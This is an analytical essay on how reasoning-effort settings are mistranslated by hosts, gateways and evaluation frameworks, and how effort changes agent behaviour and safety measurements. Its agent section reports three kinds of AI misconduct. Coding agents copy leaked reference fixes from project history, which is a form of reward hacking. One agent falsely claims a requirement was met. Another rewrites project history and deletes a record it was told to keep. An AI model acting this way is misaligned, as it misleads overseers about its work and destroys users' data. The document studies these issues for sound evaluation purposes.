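| April 7 to 9 | High | Earlier reasoning lost after an idle hour |
| April 10 to 15 | High | |
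| April 16 to 20 | High | Limits on visible text |

A study that collected data throughout this period would have mixed five treatments under one description, "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code". If it ran its control condition in early March and its experimental condition in April, the dates alone could have produced a difference. The bug would have affected an automated study, whose sessions rarely sit idle for an hour, less than one with human participants. The software version also matters, since a researcher who hadn't installed the April 10 update presumably still had the bug.

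Anthropic states that the API was unaffected. This makes sense for the effort change, because the API correctly ran the level that Claude Code sent. Researchers who called the API directly had nothing to correct for. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so researchers who wrote their own harness with it could still have been affected.

Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Anthropic had rolled out the changes quietly, but Anthropic writes that a message in the product explained the lower default. Most users kept the medium default even after the company made the setting more prominent. The bug was harder to notice, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems users reported. A research group that reran a few tasks might easily have missed them too.

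### Hosts that ignore the setting

The company that trained an open-weight model often isn't the one running it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on the 2025 AIME, 32 times on each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the median score was 93.3% on most hosts but 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an older version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the effort setting, so every request had run at medium. After the fix, Azure's median rose to 93.3%.

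OpenAI's figures support this explanation, since Azure's scores almost exactly match the model card's scores for medium before the fix and for high after it. Before the fix, a researcher comparing low, medium and high on Azure would have received medium all three times and could have concluded that effort has no effect on gpt-oss. Hu and Wang's nearly flat results could have the same cause, though nothing in their paper shows that they used such a host.

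A low score alone doesn't reveal its cause. In the same test, the host CompactifAI scored 36.7%, probably because it runs a heavily compressed version of the model. Amazon scored 83.3% at first and 80.0% in the updated results, with no public explanation. Differences between hosts also remained after the Azure fix. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts with a reference version on three other benchmarks. Azure reached 97% of the reference score, while Google Vertex reached 78% and Together AI 81%.

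Off switches can fail in the same way. One developer tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through a gateway that could send requests to six hosts. With effort set to "none", only Baseten returned zero reasoning tokens. The other five, including Z.ai, used between 85 and 185. A second switch, which set reasoning to disabled, failed on the same five hosts. It also hid the reasoning text, so a researcher who checked only the text would have thought the switch had worked. The reported tokens show that the model was still reasoning, but these were single requests, and the fault could lie in the gateway as well as in the hosts.

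### Gateways that translate it

A gateway gives researchers one format for many models, so it has to translate their settings into each model's own levels, which rarely match. For Gemini 3 models, Vercel's *AI Gateway Google and Vertex Reasoning* describes a shared effort setting that maps low to low and every other level to high. A study that requested minimal, low, medium and high would therefore test only two levels, and "minimal" would produce more reasoning than "low". If reasoning made a model more honest, the researchers would find honesty falling from minimal to low and might develop a theory to explain it. Researchers can avoid the translation by using Google's own setting, which the gateway also accepts.

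Vercel's *AI Gateway Reasoning* warns that a successful request doesn't prove that the provider honoured the effort level. On some routes, "max" becomes "xhigh". If a script contains both the shared setting and a vendor's own, the vendor's overrides the shared one without warning, so a forgotten "high" in the vendor's setting can replace a "low" in the shared one.

Docker's agent software sometimes sends no reasoning setting to the model. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* explains that the program accepts a setting for Grok and Mistral models but never passes it on. For OpenAI models before GPT-5.6, "none" only removes the setting from the request, so the model reasons at its default level. A condition meant to have no reasoning can therefore run at medium.

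A gateway that spreads requests over several hosts can also give one condition a mixture of treatments. Suppose that a share q of requests goes to a host that ignores the effort level, and that the gateway chooses hosts at random. On that host, low and high are the same, so

measured difference = (1 − q) × true difference

If half the requests went there, a true gap of 12 points in lying would appear as 6. The group would probably report a weak effect of effort and never suspect the routing.

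### How evaluation frameworks translate it

Inspect has the same job as a gateway, since it offers seven values from none to max for every model. UK AISI documents the translations in detail, which makes the collapsed conditions easy to find:

- On Mistral's reasoning models, every value except "none" becomes high.
- On DeepSeek models, medium and high are the same. DeepSeek's servers also currently run low as high on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so low, medium and high are all one treatment there.
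- On Groq, Ollama and some other hosts, high, xhigh and max all become high.
- On Gemini 3 and later models, xhigh and max become high.

"None" is the least reliable value. Inspect turns reasoning off on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 have no off switch, so Inspect drops the request to turn reasoning off and the models reason as usual. On the host Together, Inspect omits the effort setting, so the model's default applies and a researcher has to use a different setting to stop the reasoning. If a script combines "none" with xhigh effort on Opus 5, Inspect lowers the effort to high and logs a warning.

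Turning reasoning off can also change how random the output is, as on older Claude models. On GPT-5.5 and several later models, OpenAI rejects a temperature setting while the model reasons, so Inspect drops the setting with a warning and sends it only when reasoning effort is "none".

Some older models take only a thinking budget, so the software has to convert an effort level into a number of tokens, and there is no standard conversion. The table shows the budgets that three programs would assign to an older Claude model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter, another gateway, calculates the budget as a fraction of the output cap, so the result depends on the cap the researcher chose.

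| Level | Inspect | Docker (via Amazon Bedrock) | OpenRouter, 16,000-token cap | OpenRouter, 64,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| low | 4,096 | 2,048 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| medium | 10,000 | 8,192 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| high | 16,000 | 16,384 | 12,800 | 51,200 |
| xhigh, max | 32,000 | 32,768 | 15,200 | 60,800 |

"Low" can therefore mean anything from 2,048 to 12,800 tokens on the same model, and OpenRouter's "low" under the larger output cap equals its "high" under the smaller one. Raising the output cap is the usual remedy for cut-off answers, but through OpenRouter it also raises the thinking budget. A group that raised the cap for only one of its conditions would also increase the thinking budget in that condition.

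### Which model answered

A request can also reach a different model from the one it names. Claude Fable 5 and several later Claude models have safety classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. When a classifier declines a request, a weaker model such as Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In Claude's apps this happens automatically. Anthropic shows the user a notice and labels the response with the model that wrote it.

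The API substitutes another model only if the researcher requests it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a declined request normally returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". If the request includes the `fallbacks` setting, the API then tries another model, and the response's `model` field names the model that wrote the returned message. The usage data lists the attempts by both models. A script that saves only the text will miss the substitution.

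If a response is streamed and the classifier intervenes after Fable 5 has begun to write, the first piece names Fable 5, and only later pieces show that another model took over. After a substitution, the API also sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. It recognizes a conversation by its opening content, which is the same in repeated runs of one scenario, so one declined run might affect the others. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happens.

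The substitute model may also run under different settings. Fable 5 always reasons, but Opus 4.8 reasons only if the request turns reasoning on. Under these documented defaults, a request that omits the reasoning setting would get either a stronger model with reasoning or a weaker one without it, depending on the classifier.

For the first days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately degraded the model's answers to requests that appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company had stated that this would "not be visible to the user". Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust a benchmark of the model. Almost immediately, Anthropic called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It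 promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. A study of AI research tasks from those days could contain degraded answers that nobody can now identify.

The classifiers are a particular problem for safety research because they target cyberattacks, biological harm and the development of competing AI models, which are common subjects of dangerous-capability tests. They also target requests that make the model write out its reasoning, for example in a scratchpad before the answer. Varying reasoning through the prompt, as Yuan and colleagues did with other models, could trigger refusals in exactly the conditions that ask for the most reasoning.

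Inspect records each substitution for both the individual response and the whole test item. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that the fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API, and that Inspect ignores it, with a warning, on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Azure. The same evaluation script could therefore produce answers from Opus 4.8 on one platform and refusals on another. A refusal typically scores zero, like a real failure, unless the researcher sets Inspect to treat it as an error. In a test of hacking ability, the model would then appear incapable of tasks that the classifier had stopped it from attempting.

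## How effort changes the behaviour of agents

When a model answers a single question, the effort level affects one response. An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, the model reasons and calls a tool, and the harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Higher effort can lengthen the reasoning in every call, and can also change how many calls the agent makes, which tools it uses, how much it checks and when it stops.

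These changes build on each other. An agent that makes more calls usually reads more files and search results, so after a few steps the model may be in a different situation at each effort level. Suppose the invented group turns its scenarios into agent tasks. At high effort, the agent might open a file of customer complaints that it never opens at low effort, and the complaints might give it a reason to lie. The extra lying would then come from what the agent had read, even if its reasoning was no longer than at low effort.

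Each call also processes the whole history again. If the first prompt has P tokens and every call adds d tokens to the history, the model reads

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens over n calls. With P = 5,000 and d = 1,000, that is 161,000 tokens for 14 calls and 518,000 for 28. Doubling the number of calls more than triples the reading, and none of it appears in the count of reasoning tokens.

### Cost and calls on tasks solved at every level

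Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same and varied the effort. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Two of the benchmarks, the 2026 AIME and GPQA Diamond, need only one response per attempt. The models attempted each AIME question ten times and each GPQA Diamond question four times. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a Linux terminal. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent must fix or extend real software, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks, four from each of 11 projects. To save money, they ran each agent task only once per effort level.

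Higher effort could cost more simply because the agent solves harder tasks, so Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of calls rose 1.9-fold, from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input tokens rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60, roughly as expected from the formula.

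The same pattern appears in DeepSWE, a separate dataset of 113 long programming tasks with four published runs per task at each effort level. On the tasks solved at every level, Sol's cost rose 4.2-fold from low to xhigh, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose 5.2-fold. Input made up 69% to 91% of the cost at each level, while reasoning made up at most 15% in the models whose runs recorded it separately. A manipulation check based only on reasoning tokens would miss much of what changed in these runs.

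Based on these costs, Sun and colleagues described effort as a fixed multiplier. Easy tasks cost more at higher effort, which is good evidence against a pure ceiling, because easy tasks shouldn't reach one. But a fixed multiplier should give similar ratios across benchmarks, and Sol's cost from low to xhigh effort rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and about 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro. The number of calls also changed, and both formulas describe only a single response.

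### Longer reasoning or more steps

The same effort setting can affect a run differently depending on the task. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the effort of Kimi K3, which shows its full reasoning. In simulated customer service, the number of turns hardly changed as effort rose, so the agent was reasoning more between roughly the same actions. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks, the agent both reasoned more and took more turns.

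Higher effort can make an agent write more tokens but investigate less. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested six models as members of small teams, at their lightest reasoning setting and at high effort. Some tasks tested whether the model noticed a problem that was nobody's job, such as a colleague's order that would soon become more expensive. On these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more tokens at high effort, but its tool calls fell from 89 to 54 per run. It also read less of the team's shared workspace, and its success rate fell from 52% to 27%. Someone checking only the token count would have seen that the effort setting had an effect, but not that the agent had investigated less.

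At high effort, the other five models scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher overall. But all six were more likely to accept a deal that was worse for the team when negotiating with a pushy teammate, which an overall score alone would not show.

The harness also affects how much reasoning a given level produces. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could generate more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort level. Two agent studies that both report "Kimi K3 at high" may therefore have used very different amounts of reasoning.

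The number of visible reasoning tokens is an imperfect measure of useful reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had another model delete restatements and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while the agent worked. Removing 41% of the reasoning left the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0% for the full reasoning. Removing all of it reduced the success rate to 73.0%. If higher effort adds mostly restatements on some tasks, a larger token count on those tasks would be a poor measure of how much more the agent had worked out.

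### Reasoning off, longer runs

An agent can do more work with effort set to "none" than to "low". On the agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, Sun and colleagues report an average of 21.5 calls at none and 5.4 at low. The runs at none cost 4.58 times as much as those at low. They incurred no charge for reasoning tokens, but the input charge was $0.0258, compared with $0.0021 at low, because the model repeatedly processed a longer history.

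One possible reason is that an agent that reasons less chooses its actions less well and has to try more of them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that some agents in training reasoned briefly and called tools often, with a low success rate per call, while others reasoned for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. These agents learned their habits in training, whereas Luna's behaviour changed with a setting, so the comparison only suggests an explanation.

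Reasoning can also move into the visible text. On SWE-bench Verified and a set of retail customer-service tasks, Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls with effort set to "none" as with effort set to "low". Zeng and colleagues also found that it interpreted tool results more in its visible output when reasoning was off. However, Sun and colleagues list Kimi K3 as having no off setting, so the two groups may have used hosts that offered different controls.

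For Claude Sonnet 5, the "none" condition probably changed two settings at once. Sun and colleagues describe switching reasoning off in that condition and setting an effort level only in the others. If they did not set a level for "none", Anthropic's default of high would have applied, which would help explain why the model solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks at none but only 57.3% at low. In that case, the better comparison is with high, where it solved 70.8%. The apparent advantage of turning reasoning off then shrinks from 18 points to 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance in single runs.

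### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An ordered scale suggests that higher effort solves everything lower effort solves, plus some harder tasks. If Sₑ is the set of tasks solved at level e, the sets would be nested:

S(low) ⊆ S(medium) ⊆ S(high)

The recorded results don't fit this pattern. From high to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five Terminal-Bench tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at their highest level on at least one Terminal-Bench task that they had solved at their lowest. Overall scores still rose more often than they fell:

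| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% (xhigh) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% (xhigh) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% (xhigh) |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | – | 71.9% | 71.9% (max) |
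| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% (max) |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | – | 80.9% | 73.0% (max) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | – | 64.0% | 69.7% (max) |

A model can solve a task at a lower effort level and fail it at a higher one by chance, so such losses don't show that higher effort made the tasks harder for it. If its chance of solving a task is 50% at both levels, this will happen a quarter of the time. For Sol, 13 outcomes changed between high and xhigh, splitting five to eight. If each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

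Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and examined the four runs per level in DeepSWE, counting a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. All five models in that dataset still lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. From high to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12. But chance can also produce such losses. A task with a 30% chance of success per run at both levels has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs at the lower level and failing all four at the higher one. Sun and colleagues report that the losses occurred at about the rate expected by chance, and don't treat them as evidence that more effort makes success on a task less likely.

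Time and cost limits, like a shared output cap, could also make agents fail more tasks at high effort. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a set time, and Sun and colleagues counted any SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 as a failure, even if its solution passed. Runs at high effort are slower and more expensive, so they are more likely to reach either limit.

The researchers recommend starting at the lowest level and retrying only the failed tasks at the highest. On every benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest level, but it couldn't have done worse, because the calculation counts a task as solved if either recorded run succeeded. A fairer comparison allows two attempts either way. On DeepSWE, Sol solved 76.8% of tasks with one attempt at low and a retry at xhigh, but 79.9% with both attempts at xhigh. A test of dangerous capabilities aims to find out what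 the model can do, so the number of attempts matters as well as the level.

#### Earlier and newer comparisons

The best-known large comparison in 2025 was Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks. Four of the models ran at two reasoning settings. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this claim, but the 21 combinations include ties.

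The result is weak evidence that higher effort does harm. If the setting made no difference and ties never occurred, higher effort would do worse in at least 21 of 36 independent comparisons about one time in five. The treatment was also mild by current standards. Three of the four models were Claude models, run either with reasoning off or at "high", and "high" meant a thinking budget of only 4,096 tokens. The finding shows that more reasoning didn't reliably help the agents of 2025, but it doesn't describe the effort levels of late 2026.

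Newer studies also find that performance rises less reliably than resource use. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents build statistical models of how people play a word game. They planned 144 runs across three effort levels per agent, two tasks and several other conditions. From the lowest to the highest effort level, the median token count, excluding cached text, rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for OpenAI's Codex. The agents also wrote longer programs, but the quality of their statistical models hardly changed. Each combination ran only once, so the study could have missed small improvements. The paper's "low" level for Claude Code was Anthropic's medium.

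Tests that are too easy can't show an improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on two software tasks at five effort levels, after confirming that the five requests differed. The model earned full marks at every level, including the default. Turns, time and cost rose steadily with effort on one task and fluctuated on the other.

A newer source, CursorBench, covers many more models and lists most of them once per effort level. Its tasks come from real sessions with the coding product Cursor. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the results with the cost, tokens and number of steps per task. These averages show whether a higher score came with longer runs, but not what the agents did in the extra steps.

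### Solving the problem or finding the answer

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents used some of the extra steps to look up the answer. The benchmark uses changes that programmers have already made to real software. In the original version, the agent's copy of each project includes a stored history of changes, which can contain the reference fix. An agent can copy this fix instead of working out its own.

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low and 75.0% at xhigh. They then removed the history and restricted internet access to a list of sites that supply software packages. In this sealed version, Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Its score at low was also 59.1%, so the gain from low to xhigh disappeared. The scores for all eight models show how much the leak mattered:

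| Model | Levels compared | Tasks solved of 44, original version | Tasks solved of 44, sealed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low → xhigh | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low → xhigh | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → xhigh | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low → xhigh | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | high → max | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | low → max | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
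| Kimi K3 | low → max | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low → max | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

The average gain from the lowest reasoning level to the highest fell from 26 percentage points to 8. Each row is uncertain because it compares single runs on 44 tasks, but the gain shrank for every model.

A score can rise in this way even if the model gets no better at solving problems. Let rₑ be the share of tasks on which the agent reads the fix at level e, g its success rate on those tasks, and p its success rate on the others. Then

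score(e) = rₑ × g + (1 − rₑ) × p

If g is 85% and p is 55% at both effort levels, the formula with Sol's rates of reading the fix gives 59.8% at low and 77.5% at xhigh, close to the actual scores of 61.4% and 77.3%. Retrieval alone could therefore explain the whole gain, but I chose g and p to fit the scores, so the match doesn't prove that it does.

Reading the fix also doesn't always determine whether a run succeeds. On one task, the benchmark scored Sol's runs as solved both with reasoning off and at xhigh. The run with reasoning off took 15 calls and cost $0.19. At xhigh, Sol did much the same work, then searched the history, found the reference fix, replaced its own file with the official one and confirmed that the two matched. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

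The sealed version may in turn understate what higher effort can do. Sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2% of sealed tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low. The restrictions blocked these attempts, which used up calls the agent could have spent on the problem. They may also have blocked some legitimate research.

The sealing method comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model in the comparison. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 11.7 points from low to max effort in the open version and 7.7 in the sealed one. Sealing therefore removed about a third of the gain, a smaller share than in Sun and colleagues' results. The gap between the versions was 5.2 points at low, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max, so it didn't grow steadily with effort. Jain also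 notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so the effect of effort may depend on the prompt.

It is hard to seal a benchmark completely. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar repair, which hides the history and blocks GitHub, the site that hosts many of the projects. It warns that the repair may not be comprehensive and that official copies of the benchmark may still contain the leak. A researcher who compares effort levels therefore also needs to search the agents' logs at every level for retrieved answers.

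### More checking, with mixed results

Agents also check their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in a sample of runs, including those where the agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected. On the sealed SWE-Bench Pro tasks, all eight models checked more at their highest level than at their lowest reasoning level. This held for tasks they solved at both levels and for tasks they failed at both, so the extra checks often did not change the outcome.

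Checking may still help on other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, since easier tasks may give an agent more opportunity to check its work. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when a setting makes the same agent check more.

An agent's checks can also miss what the task requires. In a Terminal-Bench task on designing DNA sequences, Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's own test of that requirement. Its low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a software project. At max effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve, while its run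 at a lower level passed. A study of destructive actions would count that deletion as harm at max effort, but researchers couldn't tell from the token count alone whether it came from longer reasoning or from the agent doing more.

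## Safety results measured at different settings

Researchers have measured several kinds of safety outcome at different effort levels. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, recorded how often models helped with harmful requests. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, recorded which values a model favoured in dilemmas. In the deception game in *Lies We Can See*, GPT-5-mini won less often at high effort. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested whether a second model could identify what the first was doing from its reasoning.

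| Study | Model and levels | Sample | Result from lowest to highest level | Evidence that reasoning increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high | 300 prompts per text length and level | Safe responses rose from 72% to 92% on short prompts and from 12% to 63% on the longest | Yes, longer reasoning |
| *Lies We Can See* | GPT-5-mini at its original setting and at high | 24 matches at high | Wins as the imposter fell from 58% to 21% | None reported |
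| Won and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 at all five levels | 720 answers per level | No detectable change in choices | Weak: reasoning on 0% of answers at low and 21.8% at max |
| Guan and colleagues | Four OpenAI models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several levels each | 13 evaluations, fewer for Claude | The monitor's score generally rose | Yes, scores plotted against reasoning length |

A single change of setting could make a model refuse more often and make it easier to monitor without changing how often it lies, so each result needs to be interpreted separately.

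### Requests whose harm is implied

Most refusal tests state the harmful request outright. Fu and colleagues also tested requests whose purpose became clear only when the model combined information from different parts of a text. They used three implied versions of each of 100 harmful aims, presented either alone or inside texts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe.

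Without surrounding text, gpt-oss-120b responded safely in 72% of cases at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In the 64,000-token texts, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. Each figure is based on about 300 prompts, so chance can't explain the rise from low to high. But the size of the effect depends heavily on which levels a study compares. Without surrounding text, the difference between medium and high was only one percentage point.

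The paper also gives averages across text lengths of 27.0% at low, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The average for low can't be an equally weighted mean of the three lengths, because even a score of 0% at the middle length would give 28%. It may include other lengths or be an error, so the figures for each length are safer to use.

Fu and colleagues checked the length of the reasoning and, for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also read what it contained. These are the results for 16,000-token texts:

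| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning, in characters | 311 | 1,949 | 3,884 |
| Safe responses | 7% | 60% | 76% |
| Complied without recognizing the harm | 72.7% | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| Complied with a warning | 20.3% | 17.7% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases in which the model had previously failed to notice that the request was harmful. This suggests that the model needs some reasoning to see that the pieces are harmful together. However, with only 311 characters of written reasoning, or about 50 words, a model may sometimes recognize the harm without writing it down, so the table probably overstates how much recognition changed. But compliance also fell sharply, which a change in what the model writes down can't explain.

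Low effort looked less safe, even though higher effort might help a model piece together the request, which it must do to fulfil the harmful aim. That effect would make low effort look safer, so the possibility strengthens the result.

A more serious objection is that any response short of full compliance counted as safe, even a vague or incomplete one. If high effort caused more responses to run out of tokens, the safe rate would rise without any change in the model's willingness to help. The word that sets the effort level in the gpt-oss prompt could also make the model more cautious before it starts reasoning. Fu and colleagues recognize part of this problem, calling effort "a diagnostic intervention rather than a defense" because it may affect self-correction, response style and whether the model applies its safety policies.

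The study therefore supports the claim that raising effort makes gpt-oss less likely to fulfil harmful aims it has to infer. It provides little evidence about requests that state the harmful aim outright, because gpt-oss-120b already responded safely to 98% to 100% of those at its default effort, leaving almost no room for improvement.

### Winning a deception game

The imposter win rate measures how well a model carries out a deception that the rules require. The game assigned two of the eight players to be imposters, and they could win only by eliminating crew members or running out the clock. Testing willingness to deceive requires scenarios in which the model could also be honest, like those that Yuan and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini's lower win rate as the imposter therefore does not show that high effort made it less willing to deceive.

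Lying and winning were only loosely connected in the researchers' own data. In 192 matches between other models, a judge model counted 23 kinds of deceptive act. The most common, pretending to carry out a mission, was counted 2,194 times and had a correlation of −0.07 with winning. The correlation for false alibis was −0.02. The strongest correlation, 0.43, was for kills that took account of possible witnesses. An imposter could therefore lie more often without winning more matches, or lose because it never attacked, even if it lied as often as before.

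*Lies We Can See* also compares the win rates of 12 models with their scores on MASK, a test of whether a model stays truthful under pressure to lie. More honest models won slightly less often as imposters, but the correlation was −0.16 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but this result doesn't support using the win rate as a measure of honesty.

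At high effort, GPT-5-mini waited until no witness was near before attacking, which looks more like careful concealment than reluctance to deceive. To tell whether the model deceived less at high effort, the researchers would have to count its deceptive acts at both effort levels and adjust for how many opportunities it had at each.

The drop is probably real. The baseline was presumably 14 wins in 24 matches, against 5 in 24 at high effort, and a standard test gives p < 0.01. But the comparison covers one model in one configuration, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. They give no count of reasoning tokens and describe the baseline only as the original setting. OpenAI's default for GPT-5-mini is medium, so the study probably compared medium with high.

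### When the treatment rarely takes hold

Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 18 dilemmas, such as candour against care or loyalty against fairness, and had it answer each with a single letter. Each dilemma came up 40 times at every effort level, with the two options swapped in half of the draws. If P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given option, the researchers' index of how firmly it chose is

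concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice in each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly. An even split can also mean that the model always answers "B", whatever B stands for. The researchers therefore counted the dilemmas in which the model's most frequent letter stayed the same after they swapped the options.

| Effort | Draws with reasoning | Concentration | Dilemmas with the same letter after swapping |
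|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 of 720 | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| medium | 0 of 720 | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| high | 24 of 720 | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| xhigh | 81 of 720 | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
| max | 157 of 720 | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

Like Hu and Wang, they checked whether the levels had changed the reasoning, and the result affects how to interpret all their other findings. The levels had an effect, but even at max the model gave 78% of its answers without any visible reasoning. At low and medium it never reasoned visibly, so comparing those two levels would have meant comparing two conditions without visible reasoning.

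Let q be the share of draws with reasoning at the higher level, and τ the average effect of reasoning on those draws. If the model never reasons at the lower level, and the label matters only by making it reason, then

difference between the levels = q × τ

Suppose the invented group's model reasoned as rarely as this and lied in 30% of runs without reasoning, and that reasoning completely prevented lying. Lying would still fall only to 23.5% at max, and with 500 independent runs per level the group would have about a 65% chance of detecting the difference. At high, lying would fall to 29.0%, and the chance of detecting the difference would be about 6%, barely above the rate of false alarms. The group could easily report, wrongly, that reasoning has no effect on lying.

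The null result from Won and colleagues is evidence against a drastic effect of reasoning, but it leaves a modest effect possible. If reasoning had made the model choose at random whenever it occurred, and had occurred equally often in every dilemma, the concentration index at max would have dropped to about 0.74, but it was 0.936. If reasoning had instead moved 10% of the draws where it occurred away from the usual choice, the index would have fallen by only about 0.04, which is roughly how much it differs across the five levels.

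Elsewhere in the study, the researchers had found models that often answered by letter, and a critic could object that those models hadn't had enough room to reason. The researchers take the flat results for Opus 5 as evidence against this objection, at least for this model and prompt, but they explicitly don't conclude that reasoning is irrelevant to a model's values. Even this limited conclusion seems too strong, because Opus 5 hardly ever answered by letter at low effort, which left little for higher effort to correct. Its choices were also nearly as firm as the index allows, so reasoning could hardly have made them firmer.

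In such a study, comparing the draws with reasoning to those without it, all at max effort, would mostly compare different dilemmas. Under another set of conditions at max effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned in 32 of 40 draws on one dilemma and in none of the draws on nine others. The dilemmas on which a model reasons may also be the ones where its choice is least settled.

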